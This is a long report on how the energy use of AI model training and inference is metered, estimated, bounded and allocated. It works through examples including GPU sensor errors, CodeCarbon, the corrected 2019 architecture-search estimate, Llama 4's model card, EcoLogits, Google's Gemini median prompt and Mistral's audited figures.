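Controllers differ in how often they take readings and how accurate those readings are. On the HPE machines that McDaniel and colleagues used, the board sensors update every 100 ms. In tests during product development, they were within 5% of the true value on Frontier and 1% on Portage. Two of the four processors in each Portage server share their supply with network cards, so the researchers had to subtract about 30 W from those processors' readings to exclude power used by other equipment. Kocher and colleagues note that the controllers on most modern servers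 usually take a reading only once every five minutes, which is often enough for a steady load but not for a short one.

A rack power distribution unit measures the electricity entering the servers, so its reading includes the losses in their power supplies. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a benchmark of AI inference, takes whole-server power from either the management controller or a rack unit but gives no accuracy for either. Yang, Kocher and their colleagues put their reference meters on single cards or servers, so their results can't be assumed to apply to racks. An auditor would need the manufacturer's accuracy rating for the rack unit and a calibration certificate for that unit.

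A facility meter of accuracy class 2 can be off by up to roughly 240 MWh on a reading of 12,000 MWh. The accuracy class covers the metered total but not the share attributed to one model.

### CodeCarbon against a plug-in meter

Many researchers use CodeCarbon instead of reading these instruments themselves. This free software library collects GPU and processor readings, fills some gaps with assumptions and converts the energy into emissions. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) checked it against an inexpensive plug-in energy meter, using a camera to photograph the display. The test covered 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on one workstation with an NVIDIA RTX 4090. Each image model ran for two minutes and each language model for 15, and Fischer averaged three runs.

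CodeCarbon consistently underestimated energy use by 20–30%. A simpler method, which multiplies running time by a fixed 300 W for the GPU, gave figures up to 40% too high for small models and up to 40% too low for large ones. The workstation drew 534 W with the most power-intensive model.

Fischer doesn't give the meter's accuracy. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) used a socket meter with an error of up to 3.5%, and an error of that size couldn't explain the 20–30% gap. The more likely cause is equipment that CodeCarbon can't read, such as the power supply and fans. Because the gap was measured on only one workstation, it is a reason for caution about CodeCarbon's figures but can't be used to correct them.

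Kocher and colleagues found that CodeCarbon was only 10.3% off on their H100 server, but this was partly luck. The library assumed that memory draws 3 W per 8 GB, or 750 W for the server's 2,000 GB, when it actually drew about 12 W. The overestimate happened to offset most of the power drawn by equipment that CodeCarbon left out, but it would not have done so on a server with less memory. When Kocher and colleagues replaced the assumption with a calibration run on the same server, the maximum error fell to 6.6%.

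### Errors that average out and errors that remain

Random error varies from one reading to the next and tends to cancel over many readings. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives an idea of its size. When the same training tasks ran four times on each of six GPU models, mean power varied by 0.2–1.7% between repeats. If readings are independent, averaging *n* of them divides the random error by √*n*. Systematic error shifts every reading in the same direction. For example, a resistor that makes a card read 5% high today will probably do the same next month.

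An error that is constant for one card can vary randomly across a fleet. If 10,000 cards have independent errors of about 5%, and all use similar amounts of energy, their total is off by only about 0.05%. But if a supplier's resistors all make readings 2% too high, the total is also 2% too high, so Yang and colleagues are right to warn that errors may not cancel. Adding more servers also doesn't correct for equipment left out of the measurements. If the reading for each of 10,000 servers omits 44% of the server's energy, the total omits 44% as well.

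A hypothetical GPU draws 300 W for three quarters of the time and 700 W, in short spikes, for the remaining quarter, so its average is 400 W. If a sensor records only 25 ms of every 100 ms, and each reading falls either on a spike or between spikes, the error in a single reading has a standard deviation of 173 W.

| | One prompt (0.9 seconds) | Training (30 days) |
|---|---|---|
| True energy | 0.10 Wh | 288 kWh |
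| Number of readings | 9 | 25.9 million |
| Typical random error | 14% | Less than 0.01% |
| Error if the resistor is 5% off | 5% | 5%, or 14.4 kWh |

For about one prompt in 13, all nine readings would fall between spikes and give 0.075 Wh, a quarter too low. Over the month, the sensor misses three quarters of the spikes and three quarters of everything else, so the average is right and the resistor is the only remaining source of error.

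This works only if the spikes aren't synchronized with the sensor's readings. If the computation repeated exactly every 100 ms, each reading would fall on the same part of the cycle, and a longer run wouldn't help. Yang and colleagues came close to this with a 100 ms cycle on an A100, and the standard deviation of the error reached 30%. Adding short pauses between repetitions, so that the readings fell on different parts of the cycle, brought it below 5%.

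Delay causes a different error, because the default reading on many recent NVIDIA cards is an average over the past second. Suppose a GPU idles at 100 W and then draws 400 W for a 0.9-second prompt. The reading rises gradually and averages 235 W during the prompt, which understates the energy by 41%. Repeating the prompt many times with a rest after each doesn't reduce the error, but running the prompts back to back removes most of it.

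*Kareus* (2026), a system for reducing training energy, repeats each piece of a training step over five seconds until the readings settle. *FinGraV* (2024) found that, without such precautions, power readings for very short tasks on AMD's MI300X can be wrong by up to 80%. For a service that runs all day, dividing the energy used over a long period by the number of prompts, as Google did, is safer than trying to time one prompt.

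### Calibration, clocks and missing data

A measurement is traceable if a documented chain of comparisons connects the instrument to a recognised standard, with a stated uncertainty at each step. GPU sensors could be made traceable in this way. Yang and colleagues compared them with an external meter and found each card's error so regular that correcting for it removed nearly all of it. But someone would have to test every card and record the result with its serial number, which is a lot of work in a data centre with tens of thousands of GPUs.

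A sensor's calibration also has to stay accurate over time. Van der Vlugt and colleagues calibrate PowerSensor3 against a known power supply and store the correction in the device. Its average reading moved by only ±0.09 W over 50 hours, and they conclude that one calibration at production is enough. A 50-hour test seems like weak evidence for a sensor that may stay in a server for years.

The log should also record the driver version and the power query used, because a reading of 600 W is ambiguous without them. On many NVIDIA cards, the standard power query returned a one-second average before March 2023, a 100 ms average under driver version 530, and a one-second average again after that. On the Grace Hopper, which combines a GPU and a processor in one package, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" GPU reading included the processor.

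To attribute energy to a job, someone must also match the power log with the job's start and end times. McDaniel and colleagues describe three steps that run on separate schedules: the sensor takes a reading, the driver publishes it, and a program collects it. Each step can add delay, and a program that polls faster than the driver publishes collects the same value again. A one-second clock error is trivial in a month of training, but it assigns the energy of a 0.9-second prompt to the wrong request.

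Gaps in the readings do less harm to a running energy total than to power samples, because the next reading of the total includes the energy used during the gap. But the total can reset. NVIDIA's counter restarts when the driver reloads, and RAPL's registers return to zero when they are full, so *Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL During Workflow Execution* recommends checking them at short intervals. Gaps in power samples have to be filled with some value, and zero is the easiest choice but gives the lowest energy figure. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* guards against this by recording which mechanism produced each energy value and never accepting zero as a measurement.

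*Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) provides the sort of records an auditor would want. It reports the longest gap between power readings on each of two machines (0.18 and 1.04 seconds), lists driver versions and chip settings, and uses digital fingerprints to link every summary to its raw logs. An auditor could use the fingerprints to detect a later change to a log, but not to check whether the sensor was accurate.

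A measured figure without such records can deserve less trust than a careful estimate. For the smaller image models in Fischer's tests, the fixed 300 W came closer to the meter than CodeCarbon's live readings did. A hundred servers like the one Luo and colleagues measured would use 140.6 MWh in 1,000 hours. A provider that logged only the GPUs would report 78.5 MWh as measured, which is 44% too low, and give no range. A provider with no logs might assume 1.3 kW per server, give or take 20%, and report an estimate of 130 MWh with a range of 104 to 156. That estimate is 8% too low, but its range includes the true value.

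## Estimated energy: from compute, chip-hours and outside evidence

A provider without usable meter readings can still calculate its training energy from what it does know, such as how many chips it ran and for how long. One chip running for one hour is a chip-hour, and the calculation is:

energy = chips × hours × average power per chip × server overhead × PUE

The server overhead is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its AI chips, so it accounts for the processors, memory and fans. PUE then adds cooling and losses. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) use nearly the same formula in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, but their average power already includes the rest of the server. They consider the calculation straightforward for whoever trained the model, since that person knows how many chips ran and for how long.

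Someone who knows only how many arithmetic operations the training took has to work out the chip-hours first:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The rest of the calculation is the same as before.

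### A worked example

The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's Code of Practice gives 2.4 × 10^25 operations as a sample entry for training compute. The other inputs below are illustrative. They assume chips like NVIDIA's H100, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a power draw of 0.7 kW, running at 40% utilisation, with a server overhead factor of 1.3 and a PUE of 1.1. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 1,000 MWh.

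| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed achieved | 989 trillion × 0.40 | 395.6 trillion operations per second |
| Chip-hours | 2.4 × 10^25 ÷ 395.6 trillion ÷ 3,600 | 16.9 million |
| Energy of the chips | × 0.7 kW | 11.8 GWh |
| Energy of the servers | × 1.3 | 15.3 GWh |
| Energy of the facility | × 1.1 | 16.9 GWh |

The final figure in GWh matches the figure in millions of chip-hours only because 0.7 × 1.3 × 1.1 happens to be almost exactly 1. The number of chips doesn't affect the result, since twice as many chips would finish in half the time.

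The energy estimate depends on utilisation, which outsiders rarely know. The same training run would use 22.5 GWh at 30% utilisation and 13.5 GWh at 50%.

The form's sample entry for training energy is 100 MWh, about 170 times less than this result. The sample entries only illustrate the format and needn't describe the same model. But if a provider submitted those two entries for a real model, the AI Office could make its own estimate from the compute and would have good reason to ask about the discrepancy.

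### How the errors combine

Suppose the provider knows its utilisation to within 15%, the power of its servers to within 10% and its PUE to within 3%. If these errors are independent, they are unlikely all to push the result in the same direction, so simply adding them would overstate the uncertainty. Instead they add in quadrature, meaning that one squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

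√(15² + 10² + 3²) = √334 ≈ 18%

The estimate of 16.9 GWh then has a range of about 13.8 to 20.0 GWh. The 10% margin for power is plausible because Patterson and colleagues found that average power varied between models by 2% to 11%, depending on the type of chip.

The largest error accounts for most of the combined uncertainty. If the provider knew its exact PUE, the combined uncertainty would still be 18%. If it used its actual chip-hours, which providers normally know, it would not need to estimate utilisation and the uncertainty would fall to about 10%. The operation count is therefore mainly useful to a provider as a cross-check. The form nevertheless requires two significant figures for operations and only one for chip time, which it records in "hardware days". An entry of 1 × 10^5 days could mean as many as 150,000, so an outside estimate based on it could be a third too low from rounding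 alone.

The provider in the example would enter 17,000 MWh for energy. This figure is rounded to the nearest 1,000 MWh, but the estimate is uncertain by about 3,000 MWh either way. Rounding to one significant figure would be worse, since it would give 20,000 MWh, the top of the range. The provider could state the range in its description of the method.

Combining errors in quadrature doesn't work for a shared bias, the counterpart of a sensor's systematic error. The 0.7 kW in the example is the H100's rated maximum. If the chips actually averaged 0.56 kW, the true energy would be 13.5 GWh, just outside the calculated range, and the estimate would be 25% too high. Over ten similar runs, independent errors of 18% per run would shrink to about 6% of the total, but the 25% overestimate would remain.

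### The same assumptions applied to GPT-3

Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used 1,287 MWh. They calculated this from compute, using measured inputs from OpenAI. Training took 3.14 × 10^23 operations on NVIDIA V100 chips, each achieving 24.6 trillion operations per second and drawing 330 W, including its share of the server. The data centre's PUE was 1.10.

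The V100's peak is 125 trillion operations per second, so utilisation was only about 20%. Someone without OpenAI's inputs might have used the assumptions from the worked example, along with the chip's rated 300 W:

| Inputs for GPT-3 | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Measured speed and power | 1,287 MWh | |
| Measured speed, rated power × 1.3 | 1,521 MWh | 18% too high |
| 40% utilisation, measured power | 633 MWh | 51% too low |
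| 40% utilisation, rated power × 1.3 | 748 MWh | 42% too low |

In the last row the two errors partly cancel, which makes the estimate look better than its assumptions deserve.

The error from using rated power to estimate energy depends on the chip. A V100 with its share of the server drew slightly more than the chip's rating, so an estimate from rated power with no server overhead would have been only 9% low. Google's AI chip, the TPU v3, is rated at 450 W but averaged 283 W with its share of the server, so the same method would give an estimate 59% too high. Patterson and colleagues explain that GPUs adjust their speed and voltage to run closer to their limit, which these TPUs couldn't do.

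They also compared their results with those of two free online calculators, ML Emissions and Green Algorithms. The calculators' emissions estimates were 0.53 to 2.42 times theirs. Some of that spread comes from assumptions about the electricity grid rather than energy use.

### How an estimate came out 88 times too high

In 2019 Google researchers published the results of a neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of model designs to find a better one. They wanted to improve the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the search's energy use from outside the company. They sampled the power of processors and graphics cards during training, took the number of training steps from Google's paper and assumed a PUE of 1.58. They calculated that the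 search would have used 656 MWh and emitted 284 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about five times their figure for a car's lifetime emissions, including fuel.

Patterson and colleagues, who included the researchers behind the search, put the actual energy at 7.5 MWh. Their correction has four parts:

| Correction | Divide by | Energy left |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | | 656 MWh |
| The search trained a smaller version of the Transformer | 2.3 | 281 MWh |
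| Each training step processed an eighth of the data | 8 | 35 MWh |
| Google used TPU v2 chips, which did more work per watt-hour | 3.3 | 10.7 MWh |
| Google's data centre had a PUE of 1.10 | 1.4 | 7.5 MWh |

The first two corrections fix a misunderstanding. To save money, Google's program had tested its candidates on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best ones. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every test was full size, which made their estimate 18.7 times too high. Patterson and colleagues concede that the relevant details were scattered across several parts of the search paper. The other two corrections are needed because Strubell and colleagues had estimated what the search would use on ordinary GPUs in an average data centre, which is reasonable to ask but different from the energy Google used.

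The table in Strubell and colleagues' paper also has a row with nearly the right number of chip-hours: 32,623 hours on a single TPU v2, compared with the 32,633 that Patterson and colleagues later used. The row's energy column is blank because the chip's power draw was not public. With the 208 W that Google measured and its PUE of 1.10, the row would have given 7.5 MWh, so the outside estimate could have been almost exactly right if Google had published the power figure. The GPU row did have an energy figure, but it used the training speed of the larger Transformer.

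Strubell and colleagues also made an error in the other direction by assuming too little power, 189 W per GPU. Patterson and colleagues measured 296 W on the same type of chip when they included everything in the rack. Using that figure would have raised the original estimate by more than 50%.

The correction came almost two years after the estimate, and only people with access to Google's records could have made it. Meanwhile, newspapers had reported the estimate as the figure for training a single model, although it covered a one-off search whose result many later models could reuse. The 7.5 MWh figure is well explained, but it relies on Google's own power measurements and has not been independently audited.

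### Llama 4's model card

Some developers publish chip-hours in a model card, a model's fact sheet. Meta's card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gives 7.38 million GPU-hours on H100 chips and a "training power consumption" of 700 W. The copy of the card on Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page defines the power figure as the peak power capacity per GPU, "adjusted for power usage efficiency". But 700 W is exactly the chip's rated power, so the figure can't include any upward adjustment for cooling.

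The table on NVIDIA's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page, another copy of the card, has no energy total in MWh. A reader can calculate one:

| Model | GPU-hours | GPU-hours × 700 W | With overhead of 1.3 and PUE of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.0 million | 3,500 MWh | 5,005 MWh |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38 million | 1,666 MWh | 2,382 MWh |
| Total | 7.38 million | 5,166 MWh | 7,387 MWh |

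The card's emissions figure, 1,999 tonnes, is a clue to which energy total Meta used. Meta calculated it with the average emissions of the local grid. Dividing it by 5,166 MWh gives 0.387 kg per kWh, close to the US average of about 0.384 that some estimation tools use. So Meta may have multiplied GPU-hours by rated power and an average grid figure, without adding anything for servers or cooling. It may instead have used a higher energy total and a cleaner grid, and the card doesn't provide enough information to tell.

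Llama 4 Scout also allows a check on the compute formula. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each active parameter (an internal number the model uses to process that token). NVIDIA gives 17 billion active parameters for Scout, and Meta gives about 40 trillion training tokens, so training took about 4.1 × 10^24 operations. At 40% utilisation, that would take 2.9 million GPU-hours. Meta reports 5.0 million, which implies a utilisation of about 23%. The reported hours may include restarts or other work that the rule of thumb leaves out, but the chips used electricity during those hours too. At 23% utilisation, the worked example would give about 29 GWh, compared with 22.5 GWh at 30%.

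Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on disclosure, gives the card no credit for energy because watts measure power, not energy. This is correct but somewhat harsh, since the card also gives GPU-hours, which supply most of what is needed to calculate energy. Meta's figures would be enough for an estimate in MWh on the AI Act's form.

CRFM's example of a good answer is also flawed. The imaginary developer divides its operations by 3.74 × 10^21 operations per MWh, a factor for NVIDIA's older A100 chip. To match that factor at its rated 400 W, an A100 would have to perform 416 trillion operations per second, but its ordinary peak is 312 trillion. The factor is apparently based on a special mode in which the chip skips zeros, and it makes no allowance for realistic utilisation. For 2.4 × 10^25 operations it gives about 6,400 MWh, less than two-fifths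 of the estimate for the newer H100. A developer who copied this example in good faith could report far too little energy.

### Outside estimates of closed models

For most commercial models, outsiders have neither chip-hours nor operation counts, and they can't run the model on their own hardware. They mainly estimate the energy of inference, because they can see the model's answers. One of the most widely used tools for this is EcoLogits, a free software library that a programmer adds to an application to get an energy estimate for each request to a commercial model. The G7 French Presidency's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) lists it among the ways to assess AI's use of resources.

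EcoLogits (Rincé and Banse, 2025) calculates GPU energy by multiplying the number of output tokens by the energy per token. The energy per token comes from a formula fitted to measurements of open models, and depends on the model's active parameters and the batch size, which is how many requests the server processes together. EcoLogits then adds a share of the energy used by the rest of the server and multiplies the total by PUE. It excludes training, network traffic and users' devices. For closed models, Rincé and Banse write that they have to make "educated guesses" about the number of parameters and the hardware.

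The batch size can make a large difference. Haverford College publishes similar formulas for its AI tracker, which use 1.2 kW for the non-GPU parts of an eight-GPU server and a batch of 64. If an answer takes ten seconds and the model occupies all eight GPUs, the answer's share of the non-GPU energy is 0.05 Wh. With a batch of 16 it would be 0.21 Wh, nearly as much as Google's total for a median Gemini prompt. Users can't see the batch size, and it changes with traffic.

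Model size is even harder to guess. RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models*, based on an interview with the non-profit behind the tool, reports that the tool's developers work from open models, leaks and estimates of development costs. They have added minimum and maximum values to their online calculator. The spreadsheet of assumptions, GenAI Impact's *Supplemental material*, opens with a warning that its data might not be accurate.

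Estimates of a model's size based on its behaviour can vary widely. In 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested models on obscure facts, on the theory that a larger model can memorise more of them, and estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis after removing ambiguous questions and correcting a discrepancy between the paper and its code, and got about 1.5 trillion. They don't consider their own number reliable either, and take the gap as evidence of how sensitive the method is. For the older GPT-4o, Li estimated 720 billion, while Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives around 200 billion.

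Even a correct total parameter count wouldn't be enough to estimate energy per token. Many models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the energy depends mostly on those active parameters. Llama 4 Scout, for example, has 109 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion per token. Li's test tracks total size much better than active size, which limits its use for estimating energy.

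EcoLogits does reasonably well when a model's size is known. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of language models for the public sector, compared EcoLogits' estimates with CodeCarbon readings for 31 runs of four open models. The median ratio of measured to estimated energy was 0.9, so the estimates were typically slightly above the readings. CodeCarbon isn't a very reliable reference, though, since Fischer found that it missed 20–30% of a workstation's energy. If it missed as much here, EcoLogits' estimates were somewhat too low. The test also couldn't check guesses about closed models, where the largest errors are likely.

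These guesses can still inform advice to public buyers. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) compares 39 open and closed models for German public authorities, with energy per request as one criterion. It uses the actual number of output tokens from nine German-language datasets, which is better than assuming a standard answer length. But for closed models with undisclosed sizes, it relies on EcoLogits' assumptions. A closed model could therefore rank above an open one because its assumed parameter count is too low.

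Other estimates multiply the time a model takes to answer by the power of the hardware it presumably runs on. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) criticises earlier work of this kind for lacking any basis in measurements. An answer may also be slow because of a queue or a busy network rather than more computing.

Estimates also depend on assumptions about the request. An early, widely repeated estimate put a ChatGPT query at 3 Wh. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* puts a typical GPT-4o query at about 0.3 Wh, and attributes the tenfold difference to better models and hardware and to an excessive token count in the older estimate. Sam Altman gave a similar figure, 0.34 Wh, but did not explain it, so it is only weak confirmation.

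Estimates designed for short chats may be badly wrong for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. At each step, an agent's model draws on the conversation so far, including any files and results it has collected. Servers cache the processed form of this text to avoid processing it again, but the model still has to read from the cache for every token it generates. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with the coding agent Claude Code. Of the 993 million tokens involved, 94.8% were cache reads and only 0.4% were output.

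EcoLogits, which counts no energy for input tokens, estimated that this work used about 10 kWh. Vartziotis and colleagues built a model that includes the energy used by cache reads, and it gave about 250 kWh. When they assumed that cache reads use no energy, their model gave 36.8 kWh. Cache reads therefore account for a factor of 6.7 in the gap between the two estimates, and other differences between the models account for the remaining factor of 3.7.

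EcoLogits' figure is probably too low for this kind of work, because reading from memory takes energy. The 250 kWh estimate could also be wrong. Vartziotis and colleagues' underlying model came within 5% to 27% of measurements for requests with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output, but the agent's requests were typically over 150,000 tokens long. Both estimates also use EcoLogits' guesses about the size of Claude's models, so both could be far off even if they had agreed. A researcher could test how much energy cache reads use by running an open model with equally long inputs on a metered server, but the size of Claude's models would still be a guess unless Anthropic disclosed it.

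## Energy of the model: system boundary and allocation

Elsworth and colleagues published two figures for Google's median Gemini prompt, 0.10 Wh and 0.24 Wh. The lower figure covers only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres, so better meters wouldn't remove the difference.

The AI Act requires a figure for the energy consumption "of the model", but a model is a file of numbers with no electricity supply of its own. Someone has to choose a system boundary, which is the list of equipment, activities and periods that the figure covers. Models also share machines, so someone has to choose an allocation rule to divide the machines' energy among them.

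### What to count

| Choice | What it adds | What Google and Mistral did |
|---|---|---|
| Chip or whole server | Processors, memory, fans | Google adds 0.06 Wh to the chips' 0.14 Wh |
| Idle and reserve machines | Servers that wait for a surge or a breakdown | Google adds 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and power losses | The building's overhead, usually through PUE | Google adds 0.02 Wh |
| Networking and storage | Data traffic inside and outside the site, stored data | Google omits both and considers traffic inside the site negligible for text |
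| Failed runs and experiments | Work that never reached the final model | Neither gives a separate figure |
| Synthetic data | Text that another model writes for training | Neither gives a separate figure |
| Post-training | Further training after the main run | Neither gives a separate figure |
| Hardware manufacture | Energy that factories use | Both count it in carbon, and neither in electricity |

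Most published estimates of inference energy cover far less than the full list. Bahi checked 132 of them and found that 127 include the AI chips and 112 the host server, but only one fully includes idle machines. Leaving idle machines out is reasonable in a benchmark that compares two models on the same chip, because the number held in reserve depends on the operator. That reason doesn't apply to a company reporting on its own service, since it keeps those machines in reserve to answer its users at busy times.

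The choice of sites can affect the reported figure as much as the choice of equipment. In the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, the chips, host processors, idle machines and overhead together used 0.17 Wh per prompt, compared with 0.24 Wh across the fleet. A developer that metered everything, but only at its most efficient sites, could therefore report a figure 29% below its own average. Season also affects the figure because cooling takes more energy in hot weather, so Google uses annual averages for PUE.

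For training, it is harder to decide which activities to count than which equipment. In an invented example, a developer's meters record 10,000 MWh for the main training run, 600 MWh for work repeated after crashes, 4,000 MWh for experiments and abandoned runs, 1,400 MWh for generating synthetic data and 3,000 MWh for post-training. On the EU's form, the developer could enter 10,000 MWh for the main run alone or the total of 19,000 MWh, and either figure would be accurate.

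The repeated work belongs in the total because the finished model needed a completed run. Post-training belongs there too because customers use the post-trained model. Much of post-training now consists of generating answers with the model and scoring them, so a company that counts all answer generation as inference could leave a large part of post-training out of its training figure.

Electricity used for experiments is harder to assign, because several later models may benefit from them. The architecture search that Strubell and colleagues tried to estimate is an example. Assigning all of its electricity to one model overstates that model's energy, but leaving it out of every model's figure means it isn't reported. Synthetic data can also create a gap. When a developer buys the text from another company, neither company's training figure includes the electricity used to generate it. A developer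 could keep a separate total for research that it doesn't assign to any model. An auditor could then at least compare the sum of that total and the models' figures with the electricity bills.

### Dividing the energy of shared machines

Suppose ten servers run two models for a day. A server draws 5 kW when busy and 2 kW when idle. The operator assigns five servers to Model A, which keeps them busy for half the day, and five to Model B, which keeps them busy all day. Excluding cooling, the metered total is 1,020 kWh. Model A produces 600 million tokens and earns €1,000, while Model B produces 200 million tokens and earns €4,000.

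| Rule | Model A's share | Model A's energy | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 20% | 204 kWh | 340 Wh |
| Busy time | 33% | 340 kWh | 567 Wh |
| Power readings on its own servers, idle time included | 41% | 420 kWh | 700 Wh |
| Capacity (number of servers) | 50% | 510 kWh | 850 Wh |
| Tokens | 75% | 765 kWh | 1,275 Wh |

The highest result is almost four times the lowest. The two models' shares add up to 1,020 kWh under each rule, so an auditor who checked only the total would find nothing wrong. An operator could also use one rule for the model it wants to promote and another for the rest, and the auditor would notice only by adding up the figures for all the models.

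In this example the power readings give the best answer, because each server runs only one model. The token rule assigns too much energy to Model A, since Model B needs six times as much server time per token. The revenue rule has little to do with electricity. If the operator halved Model A's price and sold the same amount, its allocated energy would fall from 204 to 113 kWh without any change in the machines.

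Google's method is close to the middle row of the table. It assigns to a model the energy its machines use for as long as they are reserved for it, including idle time, and divides that energy equally among the model's prompts, so a one-line question counts the same as a request to summarise a long report. Watershed, which sells carbon-accounting software, has proposed a token-based method for companies that buy AI services, partly because many already pay by the token, according to Trellis. For cloud computing more generally, BSR's *Accounting for Scope 3 Use Phase Emissions for Software Companies* recommends better data on usage time or processing intensity.

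When two models run on one server at the same time, power readings alone don't show how much energy each model used. The G7 French Presidency lists the IEEE P7100 standard, which includes methods for separating AI from other computing on shared machines. Until operators adopt a common rule for dividing the energy, they would have to state which rule they used and preferably show how much the result changes under another.

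### What Google's 0.24 Wh covers

Elsworth and colleagues calculated each machine's hourly energy use, separated out overhead and idle energy, and split the remainder between chips and host processors in proportion to the power each drew. They included the smaller models that classify, rank and route prompts behind the app, which an outside estimate would easily miss. They counted energy and prompts over at least a day, so prompts that straddled the start or end of the period made no real difference.

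Google sets the boundary by operational control, so it leaves out users' phones and the public internet. It also leaves out training and data storage, even though it controls both. The paper defers training to future work.

The median has drawn the most criticism. Joshi, in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, objects that it hides energy-intensive prompts, which may account for much of the electricity, and that Google could easily have published the average and the range as well. Elsworth and colleagues confirm that the distribution can be skewed, with a small share of prompts using a disproportionate amount of energy. They chose the median because those outliers vary a lot over time and would make the mean unrepresentative of a typical user's impact.

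That is a fair reason for publishing a median, but no reason for withholding the mean. Only the mean, multiplied by the number of prompts, gives total energy. Google's kind of median isn't especially stable, either, because it is the average for whichever model serves the middle prompt. Suppose an assistant has three models:

| Model | Energy per prompt | Share of prompts, first month | Share of prompts, second month |
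|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.24 Wh | 60% | 45% |
| Large | 0.60 Wh | 30% | 45% |
| Reasoning | 4.00 Wh | 10% | 10% |
| **Median** | | 0.24 Wh | 0.60 Wh |
| **Mean** | | 0.72 Wh | 0.78 Wh |

The median rises by a factor of 2.5 while the mean rises by 7%. The median can also fall much more than the mean, which matters for Google's claim that its median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. That claim implies a median of about 8 Wh in May 2024. Google attributes a factor of 23 to better models, and its list of improvements includes smaller models designed for efficient serving. Moving the median prompt to a smaller model does save energy on that prompt, but the 33-fold fall can't be applied to Gemini as a whole. Google doesn't publish the number of prompts or the total energy needed to calculate the overall change.

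Joshi also criticises Google for limiting its figure to text. Bahi's reference value for a short video clip is 124 Wh, although the estimates behind it range from 4.3 to 944 Wh. If one request in a thousand were for such a clip and the rest used 0.24 Wh each, video would account for about a third of the electricity. Google can reply that it labelled the figure "text prompt" and that an average of text and video would describe neither. Publishing a separate figure for video would have answered the criticism better.

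The criticism of Google's carbon figure doesn't affect its energy figure. Google reports 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent per prompt after crediting its purchases of clean electricity, and The Decoder notes that the emission factor for the local grids is almost four times as high as the one Google used. With the local factor for 2024, which Google's paper also gives, total emissions would be about 0.09 grams per prompt, including a small amount for making the hardware.

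By Google's measurement, an ordinary Gemini text prompt in May 2025 used roughly a quarter of a watt-hour, including the energy for idle machines and cooling. The figure can't be used to estimate Gemini's total electricity use or the energy used by a long research task. Outsiders can't check the measurement, because only Google has the machine logs and prompt counts.

### Mistral's audited figures and OpenAI's bare one

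Mistral AI, a French developer, had outsiders check its figures, but it didn't publish any for electricity. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) covers greenhouse gases, water and the depletion of minerals, which it expresses as an equivalent weight of the metal antimony:

| Mistral Large 2 | Training | One 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases (CO2 equivalent) | 20,400 tonnes | 1.14 g |
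| Water | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 ml |
| Minerals (antimony equivalent) | 660 kg | 0.16 mg |

The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out this life-cycle analysis with support from ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. The system boundary is wide, covering AI chips, processors, cooling and the manufacture of the hardware. In *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, Carbone 4 concedes that good data on manufacturing are scarce and asks chip makers such as NVIDIA to supply more.

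Electricity is missing because a life-cycle analysis reports environmental effects, and electricity is an input to the calculation. Carbone 4 must have had a figure, since it identifies electricity for training and inference as the main source of the emissions. A reader can't calculate that figure from the emissions without knowing the grid's carbon intensity. If 1 g of the 1.14 g came from electricity, the answer would have used 20 Wh on a grid that emits 50 g per kWh, or 2 Wh on one that emits 500 g. Mistral proposes requiring developers to report the total impact of training and the impact of each use, but with the indicators Mistral chose, such a rule still wouldn't produce the energy figure that the AI Act requires.

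The training column is also ambiguous. Mistral presents the totals as the footprint of training, but describes them as the impacts "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage". It released Large 2 only in July 2024, so that description can't be literally correct. If the totals cover training alone, the 20,400 tonnes equal the emissions from about 18 billion answers, and spreading them over that many answers would double the footprint of each one. Spreading them over 180 billion would add a tenth. If the totals already include use, adding them to the per-answer figure would count the emissions from use twice.

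The 38-fold difference between Mistral's 1.14 g and Google's 0.03 g partly reflects different accounting methods, so it doesn't show that Gemini is 38 times cleaner. Mistral uses the emissions of the local grid, and calculating Google's figure the same way lowers the ratio to about 12. The remaining difference could reflect the length of the answers, the electricity grids, the hardware or the models. Mistral specifies 400 tokens, whereas Google doesn't disclose the length of its median prompt or answer.

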